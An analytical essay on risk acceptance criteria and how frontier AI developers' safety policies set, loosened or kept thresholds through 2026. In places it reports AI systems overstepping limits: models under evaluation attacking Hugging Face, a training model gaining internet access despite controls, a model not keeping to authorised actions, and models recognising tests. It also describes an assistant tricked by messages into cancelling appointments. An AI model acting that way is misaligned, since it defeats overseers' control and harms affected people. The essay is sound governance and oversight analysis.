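*Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1984; first published in 1981) argues that people accept options rather than risks, and that a risk is only one feature of an option. A patient who agrees to an operation with a 1 in 100 chance of death has decided that the operation is better than the disease, not that 1 in 100 is an acceptable risk. If her doctor then offers a drug that works as well and carries a 1 in 10,000 risk, she will refuse the operation, although it is no more dangerous than before.

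If this is right, nobody can set a number that separates acceptable from unacceptable risks before knowing the options. An AI developer with a limit of two expected deaths a year would release a model that adds one death and mostly writes advertisements, but hold back a model that adds three deaths and helps hospitals prevent 300. In an article also titled *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) challenges the idea that some risks are too small to matter. If a developer could remove a one-in-a-million risk without giving anything up, it would have no good reason to keep it.

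Köhler and Høj's *Introduction to Risk Acceptance Criteria* describes accepting a risk as a decision about what to do and which mitigations to use. On this view, a developer has to assess the available mitigations before it can call a risk acceptable.

However, whoever sets a threshold can consider benefits and alternatives beforehand. Koessler and colleagues report that US nuclear regulators looked at coal, the competing way to generate electricity. Maritime regulators used aviation to work out how much benefit society should get for each expected death, measuring benefit by company revenue, and applied the ratio to shipping. If the ratio were £100 million per expected death (an invented figure), an activity worth £300 million a year could cause up to three expected deaths a year. A regulator could publish such a ratio before anyone designs a ship. For AI, Koessler and colleagues point out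 that revenue would miss benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. It would also count all the sales of a model that writes advertisements as a benefit to society.

Judging each option on its merits also takes more information than comparing one risk with one limit. The developer must estimate benefits and costs as well as risk, and must do so when a finished model is ready for release. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it is hard to account for harms that nobody can quantify.

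The people who benefit may not be the people at risk. The 300 patients might live in one country and the three people who die in another. Aven (2007), in *On the Ethical Justification for the Use of Risk Acceptance Criteria*, describes the usual defence of absolute limits as the claim that nobody should have to face more than a certain risk, whatever it costs to reduce. He argues that this defence depends on critical assumptions, including that a low accident risk has value in itself. But people who would bear a risk and get none of the benefit don't need that assumption to want a ceiling. Köhler and Høj also retain upper limits, as a check on other reasoning and for cases where every available mitigation is inefficient. In those cases, weighing costs against benefits could leave a very large risk in place.

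The argument is therefore an objection to using a risk limit, numerical or not, as the only test, but not to every criterion set in advance. Medical device manufacturers, for example, decide in advance how they will weigh benefits against residual risk.

### Aiming for a pass

Aven and Vinnem (2005), in *On the use of risk acceptance criteria*, proposed a system with no acceptance criteria, in which companies would choose safety measures for their cost-effectiveness, in a wide sense of the term. They disagreed with the common view in Norway that a risk analysis made no sense without upper limits on risk, which offshore companies there had by then used for more than 20 years. A Norwegian standard, NS 5814, requires acceptance criteria before the risk analysis, as Haugen and Rausand note in *Risk acceptance criteria*.

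Aven explains in *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles* why he expects limits to be weak. Suppose a government is choosing between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 as the limit on the yearly chance of an oil spill that does lasting damage. The stricter limit might one day rule out a project whose benefits would justify a higher risk, so the government picks 1 in 1,000. An oil company setting its own limit would reason the same way. Almost every project then passes, and the risk analysis only confirms what everyone expected.

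In *The regulation of the future without risk acceptance criteria?*, a presentation from Norway's petroleum safety regulator, Ersdal reports that companies carried out many analyses to compare risks with limits they clearly met. He calls this verification "trivial" and thinks it displaced work on understanding the risks and comparing alternatives.

Abrahamsen and Aven (2012), in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, want governments rather than companies to set the limits. That would help if governments chose stricter limits, as Switzerland seems to have done for tunnels. However, a limit that looks strict may still be easy for a tunnel to meet.

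Even a strict limit can lead to bad choices. Suppose the limit on the yearly chance of a fatal accident is 1 in 10,000, and an oil company has three proposals. Designs A and B are alternatives for a new platform. Option C is a new way to transfer crews to the company's older platforms.

| Proposal | Yearly chance of a fatal accident | Result under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Design A, costing £100 million | 0.9 in 10,000 | Passes |
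| Design B, costing £101 million | 0.1 in 10,000 | Passes |
| Option C, replacing a practice with a risk of 11 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 | Fails |

Design B is nine times safer than design A and costs only 1% more, but the company can meet the limit without it. If the limit applies only to new practices, it also blocks option C, so the crews continue a practice ten times as dangerous.

ALARP is the duty to keep reducing risk until further cuts would cost grossly more than they are worth. Whether it requires design B depends on how many people an accident would kill. Suppose an accident on the new platform would kill 100 people. Over 30 years, choosing B would prevent 0.0024 accidents, or 0.24 deaths. At £2 million for each death prevented, that is worth £480,000. B's extra cost of £1 million is about twice that, which probably isn't grossly disproportionate, so the company would have to build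 B. If an accident would kill ten people, the benefit would be only £48,000 and the cost about 20 times as high. The company could then make a good case for A.

The duty also has no effect if nobody thinks of design B. Ersdal warns that ALARP needs something to push companies to look for good measures, and that in practice they often refer to cost-benefit calculations instead. Aven adds that such calculations mostly use expected values and so give too little weight to uncertainty, although ALARP is supposed to err on the side of caution. *Risk Presentation and Risk Acceptance Criteria* (2007), a chapter in a book on offshore risk, favours generating alternatives and assessing them under ALARP over applying limits mechanically. A regulator could support this by asking every company which alternatives it considered and why it rejected them.

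ALARP would not allow option C, because C's risk is above the ceiling. The French rule would allow C, because it requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the old one. So would a written exception for replacements that cut the existing risk by at least half.

An exception of this kind would need careful wording for AI. Suppose an assistant adds 22 expected deaths a year and a better-protected replacement would add 2.2, just over the developer's limit of two. Blocking the replacement seems perverse if the old assistant stays on sale. But if the old assistant also stays available after the replacement is released, attackers can keep using the old one, and the release may not reduce the risk at all. The developer could also withdraw the old assistant without replacing it, which would prevent all 22 expected deaths. An exception should therefore require the developer to withdraw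 the old assistant and explain why it needs a replacement.

Aven and Vinnem's criticism applies to a limit used on its own, whether it is stated in numbers or words. But ALARP and an exception for safer replacements are also criteria, and a regulator can write them down before seeing any design.

### Estimates that nobody can rely on

Koessler and colleagues say the main argument against risk thresholds for AI is that the risk is extremely hard to estimate. Few incidents have occurred, so estimates depend on risk models and expert judgement. Nobody understands very well how AI systems work or why they fail. The relevant information is also divided between developers, who know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might attack and where society is vulnerable.

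Suppose a developer's limit is one added attack in 10,000 years, and it estimates that its model would add one in 20,000 years. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true figure lies between one in 200,000 years and one in 2,000. The model's risk could be anywhere from a twentieth of the limit to five times the limit.

An analyst may not know how wrong a risk estimate is. Aven imagines an analyst in the 1970s who estimates a 1% chance that an offshore diver will develop health problems over the next 30 years. The estimate was consistent with what people knew at the time, and a company with a 2% limit would have approved the work, but many divers later suffered severe health problems.

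Ersdal suggests deciding whether to use numerical limits by how strong the available knowledge is. Knowledge is strong if different teams get the same result without being told which methods and data to use, medium if they agree only when told, and weak if the analysis can only give insight and help compare alternatives. He thinks numerical limits work well when knowledge is strong, and recommends only qualitative analyses and criteria when it is very weak. Knowledge about AI-assisted cyberattacks seems weak, since Murray and colleagues' human and simulated experts disagreed widely about how much AI adds to the risk.

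Comparing safeguards is easier than estimating absolute risk because some of the errors cancel out. If one filter fails in 0.5% of attempts and another in 1%, the better filter lets through half as many attacks, whether attackers make one attempt a year or a hundred. A developer can therefore rank its safeguards with some confidence before it sets a risk threshold. But it can't tell from the ranking whether the best safeguards are good enough for it to release the model.

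To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, the developer needs to estimate it, and setting the threshold first doesn't make that estimate more accurate. Managers who see an estimate of four expected deaths and then decide that four is acceptable rely on the same guess about the number of attackers as managers who compare the estimate with a limit of two set beforehand. Poor estimates are therefore a reason to distrust numerical judgements whether the threshold is set before or after the assessment.

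This is why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds only to inform decisions for now. A developer might find that one of its capability thresholds seems to allow too much risk, but keep it anyway because the capability has substantial benefits or because the developer has good reasons to doubt the risk estimate. This is reasonable advice for a careful developer, but a careless one could use either reason as an excuse.

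Under a stricter version, a high risk estimate could stop a release, but approval would require other evidence in addition to a low estimate, such as an outside team's failure to get past the safeguards. Developers would then have less incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

Unreliable risk estimates are a reason to avoid only numerical criteria. For example, a developer can promise not to release a model until two outside teams have each spent a month trying to extract instructions for a weapon and failed. The developer can apply this test without knowing how many people want to build such a weapon, but a model could pass without anyone knowing how much risk remains.

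### Objectives that depend on the findings

To set a limit, a developer has to decide what the limit should cover, and it may not know that until it has examined the model. Ziosi and colleagues argue that objectives are closely tied to the scope of the assessment and the risks it uncovers, so they are difficult to fix at the start. Frontier AI systems also keep changing, which makes it unclear when a developer knows enough to set objectives.

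Suppose a developer builds an office assistant and limits the added risk from biological attacks to two expected deaths a year. A software company then connects the assistant to hospital booking systems, and testers find that patients' messages can trick it into cancelling other people's urgent appointments. The limit doesn't cover any deaths these cancellations might cause. To include them, the developer has to change the limit after seeing test results, which setting the threshold first is meant to prevent.

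Koessler and colleagues consider the related objection that general-purpose AI, like electricity, has countless uses, and that its developers can neither foresee all the consequences nor take responsibility for them. They accept the concern but point out that courts face the same problem and don't hold people liable merely for causing a harm. Regulators can likewise specify which effects count. They think thresholds may be especially justified for single events that cause large-scale harm, where no company further down the chain could be held accountable instead. An engineered pandemic would probably count, but the cancelled appointments probably wouldn't, because they would harm patients one at a time and the software company could answer for them.

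Ziosi and colleagues don't conclude that criteria for acceptable risk should wait for the results, either. A developer can set them beforehand and still leave room for discoveries if it limits the total risk from all routes to harm, including those it hasn't discovered yet. For example, it could promise to add at most two expected deaths a year in total. When testers find the problem with appointments, the developer has to count the expected deaths from it toward that limit. It needs a new estimate and perhaps better safeguards, but the limit stays the same.

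This solution depends on measuring every harm in the same unit. Ziosi and colleagues note that criteria based on capabilities are poorly suited to risks that a model's performance doesn't reveal, such as risks to fundamental rights, and those are hard to convert into expected deaths. If an assessment uncovers such a harm, the developer will need a new criterion, but it can still decide beforehand how it will make changes. For instance, it might let itself tighten a limit at any time but loosen one only for models it hasn't tested yet.

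Objectives and findings depend on each other, which is a good reason to keep criteria open to revision. A developer could still set a limit that it can change only by a procedure it has already published.

### Early mistakes

Developers who commit early may focus on the wrong capability or require safeguards that turn out to be useless. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required stronger safeguards if a model could survive and replicate by itself. In 2024, the company reduced this trigger to a checkpoint for closer examination and added a threshold for models that can automate AI research. It rewrote the policy again in February 2026.

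A developer that sticks to a mistaken commitment spends its effort on the wrong danger. Suppose it promised in 2023 to withhold any model that could answer more than half of a set of biology questions. It later learns that the questions cover textbook knowledge, and that would-be attackers mostly fail at the laboratory work. If it keeps the promise, it has to withhold models that add very little risk, but it could release a model that scores poorly on the questions and is still good at guiding someone through an experiment. Koessler and colleagues also warn that capability thresholds can be too restrictive if developers ignore the likelihood of harm, since attackers may have no access to the model or society may have improved its defences.

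In this example, the developer was wrong about how to detect the danger. If it had also set a limit of two expected deaths a year, it could have replaced the quiz and kept the limit. A limit on risk can be a mistake too, but technical discoveries are less likely to show that it is, because it depends mainly on how much harm people are prepared to allow. Early mistakes are therefore a reason to let developers revise their commitments and to leave technical details out of the ones they can't easily revise. They aren't a reason to wait for test results before setting any limit. (Developers may also want to loosen a commitment because competitors have released similar models, which is a different argument.)

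The freedom to correct mistakes is easy to abuse, because a developer that wants to release a model will tend to see any commitment that stands in its way as a mistake. Outsiders can judge a change partly by its timing. A developer that replaces a quiz with a harder laboratory test when no model is close to release is more believable than one that drops the quiz a week after a model fails it. Developers could also publish the current model's result under both the old and new rules, so that readers could see whether the change had allowed the release.

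### Harms too large to multiply

About 8 billion people are alive today, so a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing all of them comes to 8,000 expected deaths a year. A developer with a limit of two expected deaths a year would have to show that its model's yearly chance of causing human extinction was no more than 1 in 4 billion, even if the model did no other harm. No test can show that, so the developer would have to release nothing or leave extinction out of the calculation. Counting the future generations who would never be born would make the limit even harder to meet.

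Assessing mitigations first doesn't help. Managers who weigh expected deaths against benefits would still count the same 8,000 deaths, but they could weigh them against a benefit just as large and just as hard to measure, such as a small chance that the model helps prevent a catastrophe. Their decision would then depend on which tiny probability they believed.

The difficulty comes from multiplying likelihood by severity, so among numerical criteria it applies only to limits on expected harm. Aven objects to relying on expected values for extreme events because an average of 0.01 deaths can hide the possibility of millions. Regulators often set separate limits for accidents of different sizes, and a developer could likewise limit the chance of extinction without converting it into expected deaths.

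Somebody would have to choose the threshold, and rules for ordinary accidents give little guidance. Suppose a regulator started from Buhl and colleagues' figure of one in ten million a year for an accident that kills 1,000 people, and applied the Dutch nuclear rule, under which an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely. The threshold for 8 billion deaths would be about one in 640 billion billion a year, which nobody could check.

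A criterion for extreme harms doesn't have to include a probability. One option is the precautionary principle, which Aven describes as not carrying out an action if its consequences are scientifically uncertain and possibly very bad. Applied literally, the principle could rule out nearly every new frontier model, however good its safeguards are.

Aven also gives the more practical example of Norwegian offshore installations, where living quarters must have fireproof panels on walls that face process and drilling areas, even if an analyst calculates that a fire is unlikely on that installation. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model they run, regardless of how likely they think they are to need to. Norway's regulators had experience of fires on similar plants when they made their rule, whereas an AI regulator would have no experience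 of extinction and would have to choose its rules by reasoning about what might go wrong.

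## What do AI developers fix in advance, and have they kept to it?

The large AI developers mostly fix capability thresholds in advance, but they rarely state how much risk may remain once a model has crossed one. They leave that decision to senior staff when the model is nearly ready. Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had models close to their thresholds, and both changed their rules. Anthropic loosened its rules at least twice. OpenAI mostly tightened its own, but did so after seeing worrying results.

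### What each policy pins down

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developers set conditions for halting development and deployment if their mitigations are insufficient. The policies differ in what they fix beforehand to decide what counts as sufficient:

| Developer and policy | Fixed beforehand | Left to judgement |
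|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Capability thresholds and the size of harm that counts as severe | Whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Anthropic, from February 2026 | Capability thresholds, regular risk reports and dated goals for safeguards | Whether the remaining risk justifies going ahead |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Capability levels, with earlier alert thresholds | The response plan, and whether it is good enough |
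| Meta, February 2025 | Harm scenarios | Whether the model would "uniquely enable" one |
| xAI, August 2025 | Scores on two tests | How the scores relate to harm |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two capability thresholds. A model reaches High if it could significantly widen an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it could open a new one. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model must meet the same condition during development.

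OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It considers the model's capabilities, how harm could occur, the evidence on the safeguards, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It can recommend deployment, or ask for more tests or stronger safeguards. The company's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee.

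OpenAI's policy defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is half of a risk threshold, since it specifies severity but not likelihood. A model with a one in ten yearly chance of causing such a harm and a model with a one in ten million chance both pose a risk of severe harm. OpenAI would surely reject the first, but a reader can't tell from the policy the highest chance it would accept.

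OpenAI comes closer to a derived requirement when it selects safeguards. For each one, it chooses a measure of how well it works and an "efficacy threshold" that the safeguard has to reach. A filter might have to stop 99.5% of dangerous requests. But OpenAI sets these thresholds for a particular deployment, and its procedure doesn't derive them from a stated level of risk, so a team that expected its filter to stop 98% of dangerous requests could set the threshold at 97%.

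OpenAI chooses beforehand which test scores suggest that a model has crossed a capability threshold, but these scores are also provisional, because the committee's finding reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This discretion is sensible when a test is flawed, but it also lets the committee explain away a bad score.

The 2023 version of the policy had a firmer rule. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical after mitigations, and could deploy it only if the rating was medium or below. OpenAI said it dropped the two lower grades from the 2025 version because they played no part in how it carried out the work. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revision as bringing "stronger requirements" for sufficiently minimising risk. The revision did strengthen the requirement for evidence by adding a Safeguards Report, in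 which staff have to set out each route to harm, the evidence on each safeguard and the residual risk. But the limit became vaguer, because it now depends on a committee's confidence instead of a grade.

In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets new legal requirements. This framework covers smaller disasters, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model. If the residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", the company doesn't deploy the model without further mitigations.

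This looks like setting the threshold first, but the section on accepting risk gives no figure for an acceptable level. It requires OpenAI to document why it considers a risk acceptable and to name foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that justification. A developer that did this carefully would at least have a written reason to withdraw a model later. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) called the older policy "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so that policy's wording, "sufficiently minimize", still matters.

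### Anthropic's thresholds and dated goals

Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated the safeguards it plans to adopt alone from those it recommends for the whole industry, but it still sets capability thresholds. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways Anthropic can meet its threshold for automated research. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to observe or expect AI progress at twice the baseline rate. In that case, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

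OpenAI measures something similar but sets its top threshold, Critical, much higher. A model reaches it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months, or by being a superhuman AI researcher. The two companies use different baselines, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but a company whose models had tripled its pace of progress would probably have crossed Anthropic's threshold and still be well short of OpenAI's fivefold one. Neither company derives its multiple from a published limit on risk, so it is hard to say which is right.

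Anthropic also sets goals for its safeguards, with target dates. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves one from 19 February 2026. The company runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find ways around its safeguards. By 1 January 2027, it wanted an internal method that could find at least as many serious weaknesses in its chemical and biological filters as all the bounty's participants together. It said in advance how it would judge success. On 6 October, it recorded the goal as complete, after comparing an automated system with bounties run on its biological filters between April and September.

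Anthropic wrote down a criterion more than seven months before it announced the result, and kept to it. But the criterion measures how good the company is at finding vulnerabilities, and sets no limit on how many it may leave unfixed. It is also relative to how well the bounty's participants do, so the goal would become easier to meet if the best of them lost interest.

### Response plans, scenarios and pass marks

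Google DeepMind's policy resembles OpenAI's. It sets critical capability levels, and alert thresholds that a model should reach earlier, so that staff have time to prepare. When a model reaches an alert threshold, "the response plan will be reviewed and approved" by the appropriate governance bodies, according to the policy as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). The company has therefore fixed when it needs a plan, but has left the plan's contents for later. Before external release of a model that has reached a critical capability level, a company body also judges whether the model's safety case is adequate.

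In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta starts by listing catastrophic scenarios, then considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry one out. If it would, and Meta can't mitigate the risk, Meta stops development. If the model would only give significant help towards a scenario, Meta doesn't release it until mitigations reduce the risk to a moderate level. "Uniquely" is hard to judge, since an attacker can almost always get some of the same help from a textbook or another model.

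xAI was the only one of the five to publish numerical pass marks of this kind. Its policy of August 2025 required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, meaning requests for dangerous biological or chemical help. It also required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to lie. xAI called both of these risk acceptance criteria.

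Neither score measures risk. In the earlier worked example, the acceptable failure rate for safeguards was 5% of attempts for one model but only 0.5% for another that gave attackers ten times as much help. xAI's pass mark would be the same for both. The MASK score is even further from a risk estimate, because nobody knows how much more likely a catastrophe is if a model lies in 49% of tests instead of 20%.

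Unlike criteria in the other policies, such as "sufficiently minimize," xAI's pass marks let anyone who repeats the test tell whether a model passed. An ideal criterion would be equally clear and also relate to harm, but none of the five companies had one.

### How the policies scored

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared these five developers' policies with those of Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and Nvidia. The researchers, all from SaferAI, drew up 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on every criterion and published the quotations and reasoning behind each score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

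All twelve companies scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance, or risk threshold. Their policies tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them, even qualitative ones.

The researchers also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion:

| Part of the policy | Median score | Score if a company copied every best practice |
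|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks, including risk tolerance | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

A company with poor governance could find most of what it needed in other companies' policies. No company had done risk evaluation well, so even one that copied the best existing policies would be weakest in that area. The study suggests that AI companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, but may need risk analysis methods for frontier AI that researchers are still developing.

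These scores reflect a particular view of good policy, because the benchmark comes from Campos and colleagues, who want developers to state a risk tolerance first. Campos and Papadatos worked on both papers. The low marks are good evidence that companies hadn't set explicit limits, but not independent evidence that they should have. The researchers also graded only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it, so a developer that published a precise limit and ignored it would outscore one that kept a vague promise.

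According to the study, one reason to set an explicit limit is that outsiders can then see when a company weakens its standards. The study found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. Outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a retreat unless the company publishes a log of its changes and the reasons for them.

### A security standard changed before a launch

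Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. Its policy at the time tied safeguards to AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, was for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Its safeguards included filters against misuse and a security standard against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution, because it hadn't established that the model was that capable but couldn't rule it out.

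About a week before the launch, Anthropic narrowed its security standard. The earlier standard covered theft of model weights by employees, but the revised one excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, the critic of safety cases, said this weakened the requirement shortly before the company had to meet it.

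The criterion therefore existed before the model was ready, but Anthropic loosened it shortly before launch. The new version may still have been reasonable. Stopping an engineer who needs the weights for her job is much harder than stopping an outside criminal, and a company could sensibly reserve protection against insiders for more dangerous models. Anthropic also published the change, but its timing fits the concern that developers set standards in hindsight.

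A limit on the risk of theft would have made the change harder. Suppose a developer had limited the yearly chance of theft to 1 in 1,000, and estimated the chance at 0.6 in 1,000 from outsiders and 0.8 in 1,000 from employees. The total, 1.4 in 1,000, exceeds the limit, so the developer would have to strengthen its security. If its standard were instead a list of attackers to defend against, it could remove employees from the list and meet the standard without improving its security. Nobody outside Anthropic could tell how much additional risk the company's actual change allowed, because it had never stated how much the old standard allowed.

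### Thresholds that tests could not settle

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic announced the third version of its safety policy. It had previously promised not to train models beyond certain capability levels unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that the company no longer commits to suspending training automatically when safeguards aren't ready. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that it instead offered risk reports that outside experts would review, and a roadmap of goals.

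Anthropic's explanation was partly that the evidence was inconclusive. According to TuttoTech, Anthropic's models had come close to a capability threshold several times, and the company couldn't establish whether they had crossed it. In biology, the available tests could neither rule out a high risk nor demonstrate one. Anthropic had hoped that clear thresholds would persuade governments and other companies to act together, but the ambiguous results persuaded nobody. It also cited the lack of federal regulation and the disadvantage of stopping alone while competitors carried on.

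Ambiguous results are a good reason to find better thresholds, but a weaker reason to give up the promise attached to them. A developer can decide beforehand to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule that out. Anthropic did so with Opus 4 in 2025, and OpenAI describes the same practice in its governance framework as a safety margin. The rule was fairly easy to keep for Opus 4 because Anthropic had the ASL-3 safeguards ready. It becomes harder at higher levels, where nobody may know how to build the safeguards and doubtful evidence would be enough to stop development. Anthropic's decision to give up the promise makes more sense if this was the worry, though the reason would then be more the difficulty of keeping the promise than the quality of the tests.

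The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) argues that people had relied on the old promises and that dropping them will make future trust harder. It credits the company for announcing the change before acting on it. It also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the new policy, thinks making specific commitments was a mistake and aspirational goals are better.

Not every requirement became looser. According to a second post in the commentary, the new policy calls for protection against insiders, whom Anthropic had partly excluded in May 2025. Anthropic's risk reports, due every three to six months, must cover all the risk its models pose, even where competitors' models pose it too. Senior executives, the board and an outside trust get a chance to veto big advances in capability. The post nevertheless concludes that the policy is a plan that Anthropic can change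 at any time.

The new reports contain something close to a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, bases its assessment of misaligned models on numbered claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Reviewers can test such claims against the evidence. Whether a "low" expected harm is low enough is a further judgement, which the people with a veto would make after seeing the findings.

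### A level with no safeguards written for it

OpenAI's 2025 policy defined a Critical capability level but deliberately left open which safeguards a Critical model would need. Until OpenAI specified them, the policy was to "halt further development" of any model that reached the level. OpenAI expected to update the policy before that happened.

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, a different model that it was still developing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a preliminary assessment and paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

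OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Since the July incident, OpenAI had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements. Some work on Astra already met them, and the rest remained paused until it did. OpenAI also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework, which it now considered too narrow. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that much of the framework dated from 2023.

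OpenAI had a capability threshold in place before Astra and applied it cautiously, treating a model that might be Critical much as if it were. But it wrote the standard for safeguards only after the incident, while it was assessing a model that might need it, and it still hadn't made the policy revision it had expected to make beforehand. Whether OpenAI should have halted all work on Astra is debatable, because the rule applied to models that had reached the Critical level, and the company hadn't yet decided that Astra had.

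A developer that promises to halt until a standard exists can resume by writing a weak one, and it has a reason to do so while its project is stopped and its expensive model sits idle. OpenAI doesn't seem to have done this. It reported great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Some of its new rules were also precise. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. But this rule limits response time, and OpenAI didn't explain what level of risk the limit was meant to achieve.

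OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, and began releasing the model to selected organisations two days later. It therefore defined its new security requirements, applied them and started the release within two months of the July incident. Outsiders had very little time to object to the requirements before OpenAI relied on them.

### Safety cases for training, and a model held back

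At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended safety cases to an earlier stage, training. It proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed.

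This partly answers the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases start too late, because a developer that has to justify continuing a training run can still change how it trains the model. However, OpenAI's initial guidelines mostly describe good practice for discouraging models from cheating, containing them, monitoring them and investigating incidents. A developer could follow all of them without deciding how much risk a training run may carry.

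One guideline does involve a threshold. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set levels of this recognition that would block further progress. It is sensible to fix these levels early, because a developer pleased with a model's test results has little reason to look for the problem. Those results are weak evidence if the model recognises the test, since it may behave better there than elsewhere. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

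On the day OpenAI published the proposal, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) later cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards.

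OpenAI had a loose criterion beforehand. Its 2025 policy lists claims that a developer might make about a model that could cause harm by itself, and one is that the model consistently understands and follows instructions, even vague ones. The policy sets no limit on how often a model can fail and still count as consistent, so OpenAI made a judgement after seeing the results. It judged strictly, although according to the hindsight argument a company in this position will find a reason to release.

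This is a counterexample, but only one, and the circumstances were unusual. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had much more to lose from another failure than it would have a year earlier. If its judgement became stricter because people were watching, it could become more lenient when they stop. OpenAI also stated no threshold, so if it releases a successor next spring, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the model has improved enough to meet the old standard or the standard has changed.

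By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. *Managing frontier AI risk* lists safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, and acknowledges that the new requirements slow releases. At each stage, OpenAI assesses whether its combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". It had expressed the same judgement as "sufficiently minimize" in 2025 and "acceptable levels" in May 2026, and the new wording is no easier to check than either.

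OpenAI had stopped work again in the meantime. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November account, describes how a model in training got limited internet access on 20 September despite controls meant to prevent it. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being told to. As with the 30-minute rule, staff can test this safeguard against a number, but someone still has to decide when to give the instruction.

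### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated research was tested in the autumn of 2026. In its August report, the company noted that it had revised the threshold earlier that year. It also estimated that AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

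METR had seen the unredacted report, and Zinner writes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. At that rate, a year brings as much progress as 23.6 months at the baseline pace, just short of the 24 months that count as a doubling. No estimate of the pace of research is accurate enough to separate those two numbers. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed the threshold, but a company could have defended whichever answer it wanted.

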